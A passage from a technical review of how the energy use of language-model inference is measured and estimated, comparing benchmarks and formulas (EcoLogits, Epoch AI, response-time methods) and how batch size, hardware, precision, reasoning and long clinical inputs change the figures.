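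Caravaca and colleagues ran Phi-3 mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on two small L4 cards. With one user at a time, a request with 50,000 input tokens used only 3.25 times as much energy as one with 300. But at 50,000 tokens, a single request nearly filled the memory available for the cache, and sending many requests at once saved almost no energy per request. A hospital that submits whole patient records therefore can't assume that batching will save as much energy as it does for short chats.

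Images raise energy per token as well. In Chung and colleagues' tests, image-and-text requests used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text alone, and video 1.3 to 15 times. The server's CPU has to resize each image and cut it into tiles before the model converts it into tokens. With a small model, the CPU was too slow to keep the GPU busy, so the GPU drew power while idle. These figures exclude the CPU's energy, so they understate the extra energy needed to process a radiology image.

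A single energy factor for all tokens fails these tests. Separate factors for input and output tokens are much more accurate, as long as the requests resemble those in the benchmark. Most published measurements don't resemble clinical work in prompt length. Caravaca and colleagues, for example, kept their main grid below 1,000 tokens because prompts in public collections rarely exceed that.

### Batch size

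No other cause changes energy per token as much for a single model. Caravaca and colleagues sent one prompt of 300 tokens to Llama 3.1 405B and asked for 300 tokens back. The sixteen GPUs took 15.4 seconds and used 21.7 Wh. A batch of 100 such prompts took 29.4 seconds and used 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh each. The energy per output token fell from 260 J to about 7 J, a factor of 36. (The text says the GPUs were A100s and the table says H100s. The batch drew about 460 W per chip, above an A100's 400 W rating, so the table is probably right.)

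Across the models in that table, a prompt processed alone used 13 to 82 times as much energy as one in a well-filled batch. Other studies report much smaller savings because they start from a larger batch. In TokenPowerBench, raising the batch size from 32 to 1,024 requests cut energy per token by a factor of two to three, with most of the saving reached by 256. The saving Caravaca and colleagues measured is also larger because their prompts were short, which left memory free for very large batches. They note that a live service often runs below its maximum batch size to keep its answers fast.

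Chung and colleagues object to using AI Energy Score to estimate the energy use of real services because it handles one request at a time, which leaves an H100 mostly idle and inflates the energy per query. The leaderboard still allows comparisons between models under identical conditions, but a hospital that used its watt-hours to estimate a busy provider's energy use could overestimate it by a factor of ten or more.

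Batch size can also determine whether a method meant to speed up inference saves energy. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Fernandez and colleagues found that this saved up to 29% of the energy at small batch sizes but used 26% more at a batch size of 128, when the GPU had no spare capacity for tokens that the large model then rejected. Rejected tokens don't appear in the answer, so the answer's length doesn't reflect this extra work.

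Caravaca and colleagues also tried to predict energy from the model's design, the hardware, the batch and the token counts. A linear regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable, was off by about 200% on average. A random forest, which lets the effect of one variable depend on the others, was off by 8%, and by 10% on a language model left out of its training data. Energy can therefore be predicted by someone who knows the set-up, but some of the most useful inputs were the number of GPUs, their memory bandwidth and the size of the cache, all of which a closed provider can withhold. Caravaca and colleagues nevertheless offer a browser extension that applies their model to ChatGPT and Gemini, using benchmark scores and similar open models to estimate each model's size.

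### Why counting operations gives too low a figure

When no measurement exists, it is tempting to calculate energy from the arithmetic a model must do. Fernandez and colleagues tested this with a simple formula:

energy = operations × rated power / rated speed

The rated power is the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power its cooling must handle, and the rated speed is the most operations the chip can do per second. The result was compared with measurements for three sets of real request lengths, processed offline in the largest batches that fitted on an A6000 card.

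| Requests | Mean input and output tokens | Measured energy above theory, PyTorch | Measured energy above theory, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations (BurstGPT) | 257 and 35 | 507% | 64% |
| Long conversations (Azure) | 1,632 and 106 | 490% | 64% |
| Coding (Azure) | 2,511 and 23 | 103% | 27% |

The formula assumes that the chip always does arithmetic at full speed, which is far from true during decode. The coding requests came closest to the formula's prediction, probably because they consist almost entirely of input. A clinical task that extracts one code from a long note also consists mostly of input.

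The exact percentages are uncertain because Fernandez and colleagues used a rated speed of 309.7 trillion operations a second, which is NVIDIA's figure for weights with a special pattern of zeros. The card's peak for ordinary weights is half that. Using the lower figure would double the theoretical energy and put vLLM's measured energy below it, so the operation counts may also be wrong.

Calculating energy use from operation counts and a chip's rated performance may give figures that are far too low. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 9.6 trillion for 300 input and 300 output tokens. An H100 working at its peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second and its rated power of 700 W would use about 7 J. If Caravaca and colleagues' table refers to prompts of that length, Llama 3.1 8B used 27 J per prompt when prompts were processed in a batch and about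 1,000 J when a prompt was processed alone. The calculation would then be four times too low for a busy server and about 150 times too low for a single user.

### Hardware, software and power settings

Newer chips usually use less energy. Chung and colleagues compared NVIDIA's B200 with the older H100 at equal limits on the delay between tokens. The B200 used less energy per token in 63 of 72 comparisons. The median saving was 35%, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The exceptions came mainly when tokens had to arrive quickly, which forces small batches. Several H100s working together could then meet the limit with larger batches than one or two B200s.

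Running a small model on overly powerful hardware wastes energy, but hardware that is too weak for a model can also be inefficient. In Caravaca and colleagues' tests, OPT-13B used 0.18 Wh per prompt on two L4 cards and 0.08 Wh on one H100, even though an H100 draws far more power. Four A100s were usually the least efficient choice for small models.

Adding GPUs can raise or lower energy use. When Fernandez and colleagues split an 8-billion-parameter model over four GPUs instead of one, a single request finished 61% sooner but used 55% more energy. Chung and colleagues found that adding a second GPU saved energy for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One H100 has so little memory left after loading the weights that it could handle only 64 requests at once. Two H100s could handle 2,048, which cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%.

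Serving software can affect energy use about as much as a new chip. In TokenPowerBench, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM used 25 to 40% less energy per token than Transformers, a general-purpose library. Niu and colleagues also report that the two faster programs used three times as much energy as Transformers in prefill, which would make long clinical inputs more energy-intensive. But Fernandez and colleagues found that vLLM used 38% less energy than PyTorch on the coding requests, where prefill dominates. The higher prefill energy in TokenPowerBench may therefore come from a detail of its set-up.

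Operators can also limit a chip's power. *The Joule Point* (2026) tested 20 models on four GPUs at many power limits and found that the best setting cut energy per inference by 29 to 31% on large GPUs, with a small loss of speed. A company that rents its GPUs gains from full speed but does not pay the electricity bill, so it has little reason to accept the slower setting. Two providers could therefore use quite different amounts of energy per token to run the same model on the same chip, and a user would see only a slight difference in speed.

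Energy-per-token factors also go out of date. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) describes a year in which software changes alone reduced the energy that the same model used on the same hardware. In AI Energy Score's tests, Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B used 4.20 Wh per 1,000 queries in December 2025, while the smaller OLMo-1B had used 5.59 Wh in February. Changes in the models, the test software or the length of the answers could all have contributed. An old energy-per-token factor will tend to be too high for a current server running a model of the same size, but a newer model that is larger or writes more will not necessarily use less energy.

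### Numerical precision

Models normally store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation reduces this, often to 8 bits, so the chip reads less data from memory. Niu and colleagues found that FP8, an 8-bit format, cut energy per token for Llama 3.1 405B by about 30% under both light and heavy loads.

The saving is less reliable in Chung and colleagues' broader comparison. With 8 to 16 requests at once, FP8 used more energy in all seven cases, by a median of 30%, because converting numbers between formats takes extra work and the GPU was underused. With 65 to 256 requests at once, FP8 used less energy in 11 of 12 cases, but the median saving was only 11%.

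Memory explains another part of the pattern. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fills most of an L4 card's memory, and Caravaca and colleagues found that quantised versions used much less energy on that card. The advantage shrank when a second card provided room for the cache. Not knowing a closed model's precision therefore adds an error of perhaps 30% in either direction on a large server, which is small compared with the uncertainty about its batch size.

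### Reasoning

Reasoning raises energy use mainly because the model writes more. Fortune (2025) reported on AI Energy Score's December 2025 results, from a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face. Reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy to answer 1,000 prompts as models that lacked the ability or had it switched off. (Fortune writes "power", but the total for a set of prompts is energy.)

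A fixed factor would work for reasoning if the extra energy came only from extra tokens. Zähl and colleagues found that this was nearly true for a single user when they ran five models on the same 15 prompts with reasoning on and off. The last row of the table comes from Chung and colleagues, who ran Qwen 3 32B on a fully loaded B200. Their questions also differed between modes, with ordinary conversation when reasoning was off and graduate-level science when it was on.

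| Model | Server load | Energy per answer with reasoning | Energy per output token with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | One request | 1.7 times | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | One request | 2.5 times | +2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | One request | 4.0 times | +9% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | One request | 4.1 times | +4% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | One request | 7.0 times | +3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Full server | 23 times | +107% |

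On the busy server, each token used about twice as much energy as in the conversation task. The average answer grew from 627 to 7,035 tokens, and the longer caches filled the memory, so the largest possible batch fell from 512 requests to 128. To separate the two effects, Chung and colleagues also ran the conversation task at a batch size of 128. The smaller batch raised energy per token from 0.151 to 0.209 J, and the longer caches raised it further to 0.312 J.

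Multiplying that 0.151 J per token by the 7,035 tokens of a reasoning answer gives 1,062 J, but the measured figure was 2,192 J. A per-token factor measured on short chats can therefore give about half the true energy of a reasoning answer, even if every reasoning token is counted and the model and chip are the same.

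## Formulas that turn token counts into energy

When no benchmark covers a model, researchers often calculate its energy per token instead. Most of their formulas have the same basic form:

energy = a × input tokens + b × output tokens

Here a is the energy per input token and b the energy per output token. Researchers usually guess both from the model's size. A model performs a roughly fixed number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so they multiply that number by the parameter count and the energy per operation to estimate the energy per token.

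Palladino, Palermo and colleagues (2026), in *EnergyLens*, used software to search for the formula that best fitted their measurements on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Their formula also has one term for input and one for output, but both terms shrink as the batch grows and depend on how the operator splits the model across GPUs. It also includes a fixed overhead. So a and b are constant only for one batch size on one arrangement of chips. Even then, a linear formula is an approximation. *Determining Energy Efficiency Sweet Spots in Production LLM Inference* (2026) reports that energy per token reaches minima at particular input and output lengths, which no linear formula can reproduce.

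### Counting only the arithmetic

Vartziotis and colleagues offer a simple estimator for cases where the user knows only the parameter count and the tokens:

b = 0.52 pJ × 6 × parameters

A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule. The 0.52 pJ is the energy an H100-class chip uses for one operation in its matrix units, according to small hardware tests. The 6 is the assumed number of operations per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, b is 0.218 J.

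They set a to a multiple of b that rises with prompt length: 1.2 for prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, 1.8 up to 5,120, 3 up to 10,240 and 4 beyond that. The multiple applies to the whole prompt, so adding one token to a patient record of 10,240 tokens raises the estimated energy for reading it by a third.

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model receives 500 tokens and returns 500. The input takes 500 × 0.262 J and the output 500 × 0.218 J, which adds up to 240 J, or 0.067 Wh.

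### Adding memory traffic

A count of operations misses much of the energy used in decode, so the fuller version of the estimator adds a second term:

energy = 0.52 pJ × operations + 11.68 pJ × bits moved × η

The count of bits moved includes those for reading the model's weights, writing to the key-value cache and reading from that cache for every output token. The factor η (eta) corrects for inefficient memory use and increases with model size, reaching about 2.9 at 70 billion parameters. A separate correction multiplies the cache reads by a further 4.9 at that size. For the same request, Vartziotis and colleagues report 0.171 Wh, of which the arithmetic accounts for about 0.061 Wh.

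The estimator counts only one read of 24% of the weights for the request, which is odd because a server reads the weights at every decode step, 500 times for this answer, and shares each read among the requests in the batch. Each request's share would be that small only if about 2,100 requests shared every step, but Vartziotis and colleagues describe their set-up as single-request execution.

They compared the fuller version with four measurements by Caravaca and colleagues.

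| Parameters (billions) | Estimated Wh per request | Measured Wh per request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0118 | 0.0093 | +27% |
| 24 | 0.0324 | 0.0263 | +23% |
| 70 | 0.171 | 0.179 | −5% |
| 72 | 0.171 | 0.233 | −27% |

Vartziotis and colleagues fitted the formula's correction factors, which contain six adjustable coefficients, to Caravaca and colleagues' measurements. The errors of 5 to 27% therefore show only how well the formula fits data used to build it, and its error on a new model could be much larger. The last row reuses the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model. The measurements for these two models differ by 30% although the models are almost the same size, so no formula based mainly on size could match both.

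Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* that the original equations calculate the cache from the model's full internal width, whereas Llama 3 70B stores entries one eighth as wide. The published equations and constants give about 0.43 Wh with the full width and 0.11 Wh with the narrower one. Neither matches the published 0.171 Wh, so the 5% error for the 70-billion-parameter model deserves little weight.

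### Johnson's square-root formula

Johnson needed an energy estimate for the prompt-compression experiment described earlier, which used models behind APIs. The simplified formula, in joules, is:

energy = 0.15 × (input tokens + 4 × output tokens) × √(parameters in billions) × PUE

For the 70-billion-parameter model, 500 input tokens plus four times 500 output tokens equals 2,500. Multiplying this by 0.15 and by the square root of 70 gives 3,137 J. Multiplying that by a PUE of 1.2 gives 3,765 J, or 1.05 Wh.

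Johnson checked the formula against CodeCarbon readings for Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and found a mean error of about 40%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 35% for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These models are nearly the same size, so neither result tests the formula's square root, which determines how the estimate changes for larger models. Johnson planned tests on a 70-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model but had not completed them.

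The square root looks wrong. Johnson argues that energy grows more slowly than model size because of memory bandwidth limits, but the bytes a chip reads grow in proportion to the weights. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters triples Johnson's estimate, while the measured energy in the table above rises nineteenfold. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 0.35 Wh for 500 tokens in and 500 out, 38 times the measured value.

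Johnson's published results don't follow from the formula either. Under the formula, 20 output tokens from a model with just 1 billion parameters should take 14 J, even with no input tokens. Johnson lists 0.0066 J for a GPT-4o-mini call of about that length, which is over 2,000 times less.

### Why the estimates differ sixteenfold

| Method | J per input token | J per output token | Wh per request | What it includes |
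|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, simple | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.067 | GPU arithmetic |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, fuller | about 0.22 | about 1.0 | 0.171 | GPU arithmetic and memory |
| Johnson | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.05 | GPU energy and PUE of 1.2 |
| Measured by Caravaca and colleagues | – | – | 0.179 | GPU |

The per-token values for the fuller estimator assume that all the memory energy belongs to decode, which is nearly true in its equations.

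The system boundary explains only a small part of the spread. Without PUE, Johnson's estimate falls to 0.87 Wh, still almost five times the measurement. Johnson also proposes a multiplier of 1.25 for a server's processor, memory and storage, but leaves it out of the simplified formula. With both PUE and this multiplier, the estimate would be 1.31 Wh.

Batching explains much more. For 300 tokens in and 300 out, Johnson's formula gives 636 J for an 8-billion-parameter model before applying PUE. In the benchmark described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B used roughly 1,000 J for probably the same request when it ran alone, and 27 J in a full batch. Johnson's formula therefore seems to describe a graphics card serving one user, at least for small models. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that such non-production assumptions overstate energy use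 by a factor of 4 to 20. Johnson's 1.05 Wh is within that range, at about six times the measured value.

Estimates can also be too low. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) warns that published benchmarks often reflect highly optimised, busy servers, while a company's own servers may stand idle for long periods. A hospital that runs a 70-billion-parameter model for a few clinicians could use far more than 0.179 Wh per request.

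The calibration data also matter. Johnson says the constants come partly from TokenPowerBench, and cites it as showing that energy per token fell from 3–4 J on old V100 chips to 0.39 J for a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s. Johnson's formula gives an average of 3.1 J per token over the example's 1,000 tokens before applying PUE, which is close to the V100 figure. The fuller estimator agrees with the measurement largely because Vartziotis and colleagues fitted it to the same study. Their simple version needed no fitting to whole requests, but its estimate is too low by a factor of 2.7 because it leaves out memory traffic and the power a chip draws while waiting.

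### Which tokens use more energy?

The simple estimator assigns an input token 1.2 to 4 times as much energy as an output token, while Johnson assigns it a quarter as much. Johnson is right that an output token uses more energy. In the measurements described earlier, it used between 8 and more than 150 times as much as an input token, depending on the model and the batch.

The simpler of the two estimators published by Vartziotis and colleagues wrongly ranks input tokens as slightly more energy-intensive than output tokens because it counts only operations. Both kinds of token need about the same arithmetic, and longer prompts add some for attention. Decode's high energy use comes from memory reads, which this estimator omits. In the fuller estimator, an output token uses more than four times as much energy as an input token, so the two estimators imply different choices about which kind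 of token to cut first.

The error is barely noticeable for a short chat. For a 20,000-token patient record with a 200-token summary, the simple estimator assigns 99.8% of the energy to reading the record, and Johnson's formula assigns 96%. The share would be 74% if each output token used 35 times as much energy as an input token, the ratio from the small batched test described earlier. Both formulas therefore overstate how much energy a hospital would save by shortening the record and understate the effect of a longer answer or more reasoning.

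### Six operations or two?

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two for the forward pass, which produces the output, and four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. Vartziotis and colleagues still use six for inference, whereas Johnson's own derivation uses two.

With two operations per parameter, the simple estimate for the 70-billion model drops from 0.067 to 0.022 Wh, an eighth of the measured value. The uncorrected estimate is closer to the measurement because its surplus operations partly make up for the missing memory traffic. In the fuller version, the same correction lowers the estimate from 0.171 to 0.130 Wh unless someone refits the memory factors. Those factors probably already compensate for the error, since Vartziotis and colleagues adjusted them to cover the energy that the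 arithmetic did not explain.

### Active parameters and the size of a closed model

For a mixture-of-experts model, the user has to decide which parameter count to enter. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The simple estimator gives 2.1 J per output token with 671 billion and 0.12 J with 37 billion.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The original estimator from Vartziotis and colleagues counts all the parameters of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which is such a model, while the follow-up counts only the active ones. The total count clearly overstates the arithmetic, but the benchmark by Chung and colleagues showed that the active count alone can give too low an energy estimate.

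Providers of closed models often publish neither number, so analysts estimate them indirectly. Scope3, a company that estimates emissions, fits a line between the prices and parameter counts of known models to guess the size of others. But a price also includes a profit margin, and a provider can charge less by generating text more slowly. The team behind EcoLogits, a widely used estimation tool, combines measurements of open models with leaks and estimates of development costs, according to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*.

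The resulting ranges are wide. The EcoLogits list puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 200 to 600 billion active parameters. In the follow-up, Vartziotis and colleagues applied the list's lower and upper sizes to ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude and estimated that it used 105 to 585 kWh.

### EcoLogits

*EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes an open-source package that adds an energy and emissions estimate to each API call. The estimate covers the GPUs, the rest of the server, cooling and hardware manufacturing, but not training, networks or the user's device. Rincé and Banse call their figures for the size and hardware of closed models "educated guesses" and document them so that others can check and change them.

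The method first works out how many GPUs the model needs. The 70-billion model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, and EcoLogits adds 20%, which makes 168 GB. That needs three 80 GB chips, which the formula rounds up to four, the next power of two. The energy per output token, in Wh, is then:

GPUs × (1.167 × 10⁻⁶ × e^(−0.0112 × batch size) × active parameters in billions + 4.05 × 10⁻⁵)

With the default batch size of 64, 500 output tokens use 0.16 Wh, close to the 0.179 Wh that Caravaca and colleagues measured. EcoLogits then adds energy for the rest of an eight-GPU server, which it assumes draws 1.2 kW. It multiplies that power by the share of the server's GPUs in use and by the response time, then divides by the batch size. If the answer takes 43 seconds, as the tool's speed formula predicts, this adds 0.11 Wh. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 0.33 Wh.

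*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compares EcoLogits estimates with CodeCarbon readings from 31 runs of four open models. The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9. Runs on a low-power T4 card used less energy than estimated because EcoLogits assumes a chip of the A100 class. This comparison is better evidence than the fit by Vartziotis and colleagues, but it tests the formula only on models whose size is public.

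With a closed model, an error in the assumed size can have a disproportionate effect on the energy estimate. Haverford College's *Methodology* describes a browser extension that applies the EcoLogits equations to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. It assumes that GPT has 900 billion parameters, 300 billion of them active, which implies 32 GPUs and just over 4 Wh for a 500-token answer, again with a PUE of 1.2. (The GPU formula as printed omits the power of two and would give five chips, too few to hold the model.) Halving both parameter counts would cut the GPU energy by a factor of 3.4, because each chip would use less energy per token and the model would need half as many chips.

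Energy per request also depends on batch size, which EcoLogits fixes at 64, so its standard estimate is too low for a lightly used hospital server. With a batch size of 1, its equations give about 7 Wh for the 70-billion-parameter model's 500-token answer instead of 0.33 Wh. Almost all of that 21-fold rise comes from the server's non-GPU components, whose power is no longer shared among 64 requests. GPU energy rises by only half in these equations, whereas Caravaca and colleagues, who metered only GPUs, found it was at least 13 times as high when a prompt was processed alone.

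The formula has no term for input tokens, which is its most serious gap for clinical work. The table applies three methods to the 70-billion-parameter model, and the last two include PUE.

| Method | 500 tokens in, 500 out | 20,000 tokens in, 200 out |
|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, simple | 0.067 Wh | 4.9 Wh |
| EcoLogits | 0.33 Wh | 0.13 Wh |
| Johnson | 1.05 Wh | 8.7 Wh |

EcoLogits gives the lower estimate for the request with 40 times as much input, because the answer is shorter. That can't be right unless the server has already cached the record. At two operations per parameter, processing 20,000 new tokens would take an H100 2.8 seconds at its peak 16-bit speed and use 0.55 Wh at its rated power. The other two estimates are probably several times too high, since they assign so much energy to each input token relative to each output token.

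Cached input also makes estimates differ. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis and colleagues analysed nearly a billion tokens from the engineer's sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, and found that 94.8% were cached context that the model read again. A typical request had about 153,000 cached tokens, 800 new ones and 389 output tokens. EcoLogits estimates that such a request uses 0.71 Wh, while their extended estimator gives 11.5 Wh. The totals over the ten weeks were about 10 and 248 kWh, both using middle values for model size.

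A medical agent that keeps a patient's chart in context would raise the same problem, but the higher total is not a reliable correction. About 90% of it comes from cache reads, and Vartziotis and colleagues derived the energy factors for those reads from requests of only 500 input and 500 output tokens. They acknowledge that their figures are towards the high end of the plausible range. If they instead assign each cache read the energy an H100 uses to stream data from memory, their lower estimate falls from 105 to 33 kWh, which is still 4.6 times the matching EcoLogits figure. They also timed three open models and found that the time per output token rose in almost exact proportion to context length. This supports including cached tokens in an estimate but doesn't show how much energy each one uses.

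### The One Token Model

*The One Token Model* (Francois, 2026) combines live readings from the computing infrastructure with data on the language model's design and its behaviour during inference, and expresses the result as joules per output token. Francois objects to estimates based on time or fixed hardware profiles because prompt design, numerical precision and the way a model picks its next token can all change the energy used.

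A hospital could apply this method to a model on its own servers, but a closed provider doesn't share the readings this method requires. Dividing all the energy by output tokens also attributes the energy used to process a long record to the few tokens of its summary. A joules-per-token figure from record summaries would therefore be far too high for ordinary chats.

Calculation can work well when the hardware and serving set-up are known. *TokenJoule* (2026) reports a mean error of 3.4% for inference on a single GPU and 6.8% on several. The error was 9.5% across 81 runs that other researchers had measured, with no fitting to those workloads. The large errors for closed models therefore come mostly from missing information about the model and the server.

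### Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh for a GPT-4o query

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* is a 2025 estimate by a research group that tracks trends in AI. It concerns GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and sets out each guess:

1. GPT-4o has perhaps 200 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 100 to 400 billion. Epoch AI takes the top of the range and assumes that a quarter are active, which gives 100 billion.
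2. At two operations per active parameter, an answer of 500 tokens needs 10¹⁴ operations.
3. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI assumes it achieves 10% of that during inference, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
4. With its share of the server and building, each H100 has a maximum draw of about 1,500 W. Epoch AI assumes 70% of that on average, or 1,050 W.

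One second at 1,050 W is 1,050 J, or about 0.3 Wh. The low utilisation in the third step represents the time a chip spends waiting for memory.

Epoch AI uses prices to support its assumption of 10% utilisation. If H100s rented at $2 an hour ran at full speed, a million output tokens from Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents to produce. Providers charged $3.50 on average, 16 times as much. If they made no profit, utilisation would be about 6%, which would raise the GPT-4o estimate to nearly 0.5 Wh. Any profit margin would imply higher utilisation, so 10% is reasonable but rough.

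The same steps give 0.21 Wh for the 70-billion-parameter model, or 0.10 Wh for the GPU alone. Caravaca and colleagues measured 0.179 Wh at the GPU, including 500 input tokens that this calculation ignores. The estimate is within a factor of two of the measurement, which is good for a method with no fitted coefficients and suggests that the biggest uncertainty for GPT-4o is its size. Mixture-of-experts models have from about 4 to nearly 20 total parameters per active one. At 20 to 1, a model with 400 billion parameters would have 20 billion active, and the estimate would fall to 0.06 Wh.

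EcoLogits uses the total number of parameters as well as the active number. With Epoch AI's guess of 400 billion parameters, 100 billion of them active, the EcoLogits equations give 0.9 to 1.6 Wh for the same answer, depending on the response time. The two estimates therefore differ by a factor of three to five, even though they start from the same guesses about the model.

Epoch AI's headline figure of 0.3 Wh also assumes a short, typed question. The estimate rises to about 2.5 Wh for 10,000 input tokens and almost 40 Wh for 100,000, partly because the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length. More efficient forms of attention could lower both numbers, but Epoch AI did not know whether OpenAI used them. The headline figure is therefore a poor estimate when a clinician pastes in a long patient record, even if every guess about GPT-4o is correct.

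## Estimates from response time and serving speed

A provider can hide a model's size, but it can't hide how long an answer takes. Several methods therefore skip the parameter count and start from time:

energy per request = server power × time ÷ requests sharing the server

Suppose a server draws 6 kW and spends ten seconds answering 20 requests that arrived together. It uses 60,000 J, or 3,000 J (0.83 Wh) per request. Someone who sent one of those requests could observe the response time, but not the server's power draw or how many other requests it was answering.

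Energy per token depends on the throughput of the whole server. If each of the 20 users receives 30 tokens a second, the server produces 600 tokens a second and uses 10 J per token. Dividing the server's power by one user's 30 tokens a second would give 200 J per token.

### From a two-second answer to 0.42 Wh

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, applied the idea to 30 models. They took timings from Artificial Analysis, a company that regularly tests public APIs, and calculated the energy in two steps:

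time = delay to first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second for one user

energy = time × one request's share of server power × PUE

For a large closed model, the estimate of power per request assumes a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW. It also assumes that the GPUs run at 45 to 60% of their maximum power and the rest of the server at 50%, and it divides the total among eight requests. Each request's share is about 6.4% of 10.2 kW, or 0.65 kW. Multiplying by Microsoft's PUE of 1.12 raises that to 0.73 kW.

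For GPT-4o with 100 input and 300 output tokens, the result is 0.42 Wh, which implies an answer time of about 2.1 seconds. A delay of half a second followed by 190 tokens a second would fit:

0.5 s + 300 ÷ 190 = 2.1 s

2.1 s × 0.73 kW = 1.5 kJ = 0.42 Wh

Estimates from response time can account for hidden reasoning, which the visible text omits. The formula counts only the visible answer as output, so reasoning must enter through a longer delay before the first token. For a GPT-5 request with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, Jegham and colleagues estimate 2.33 Wh at the minimal reasoning setting and 17.15 Wh at the high one. A clinician using a chat window gets no token counts but could still time the answer. However, the delay before the first token also includes queueing and network time, which the formula counts as time the server spent working on the request.

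All these figures are estimates for services as they ran in 2025. Jegham and colleagues point out that their estimate of 0.42 Wh is close to the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's Sam Altman gave for an average ChatGPT query. One match is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because errors in the assumed power, hardware and batch size can cancel out.

### The assumed batch of eight

The formula divides by batch size, which can't be determined directly from response times. Jegham and colleagues argue that providers keep batches below 16 so that answers start quickly. Most of the models they studied return a first token within a second, and earlier tests found similar delays at batch sizes of 4 to 16. They chose a batch size of eight as a midpoint.

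They also tested the choice of batch size on GPT-4o. Raising it from 4 to 8 cut the estimate by about 45%, and raising it from 8 to 16 cut it by another 43%. The cuts are slightly less than half because busier GPUs are assumed to draw more power. The short query would therefore use about 0.76 Wh with a batch of 4 and 0.24 Wh with a batch of 16. With a batch of 64, at the same speed and server power, it would use 0.05 Wh. The published spread of ±0.085 Wh excludes the effect of batch size, since it reflects variation in delay and speed with the batch held at eight.

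Chung and colleagues found that larger batches make each user's tokens arrive more slowly. So when a server gets busier, each answer takes longer and uses less energy, but an estimate that assumes a fixed batch size goes up.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has released figures that allow a check. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that DeepSeek generates 14,800 tokens a second on each server of H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second. If each user receives tokens at that speed, a server was generating about 700 answers at once.

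Jegham and colleagues assumed that each server handles eight requests at once. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3 uses 8.9 Wh for 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens on DeepSeek's own servers. Their formula gives that figure if the answer takes about 38 seconds, or 26 tokens a second, so their timing was nearly right. But DeepSeek's throughput figures imply only about 0.3 Wh, or slightly more if none of the input was cached, even with every server drawing its full 10.2 kW and with the paper's PUE of 1.27. The estimate is therefore 25 to 30 times too high, almost entirely because they assumed too few simultaneous requests.

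The error for GPT-4o is probably smaller. GPT-4o produced tokens roughly nine times as fast as DeepSeek's service, and a provider has to use smaller batches to serve each user faster. How much smaller depends on the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports the throughput of each GPU when every user receives 50 tokens a second, for requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Its companion pages, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, report the same measurement for those chips.

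| Chip | Speed for one user (tokens/s) | Throughput per GPU (tokens/s) | Implied requests per eight GPUs | Energy per output token at rated GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50 | 74 | 12 | 9.4 J |
| H200 | 50 | 982 | 157 | 0.7 J |
| B300 | 50 | 1,779 | 285 | – |

The H100 and H200 have the same rated power, 700 W, and users would see the same speed from both, but the H100 uses 13 times as much energy per token, largely because it has less memory and this model is large. SemiAnalysis also tested fewer set-ups on the H100, so better software might narrow the gap. A batch size of eight is a fair guess for the H100 in this table but about 20 times too low for the H200, although Jegham and colleagues treat the two chips as equivalent.

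### Similar models with very different estimates

The published results offer another test, because some of the models are nearly the same size and should use similar amounts of energy.

| Model | 100 in, 300 out | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.27 Wh | 4.53 Wh | 19.18 Wh |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 Wh | 0.76 Wh | 1.45 Wh |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.22 Wh | 2.88 Wh |
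| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 Wh | 1.90 Wh | 3.10 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's servers | 19.25 Wh | 24.60 Wh | 29.08 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's servers | 2.35 Wh | 4.33 Wh | 7.41 Wh |

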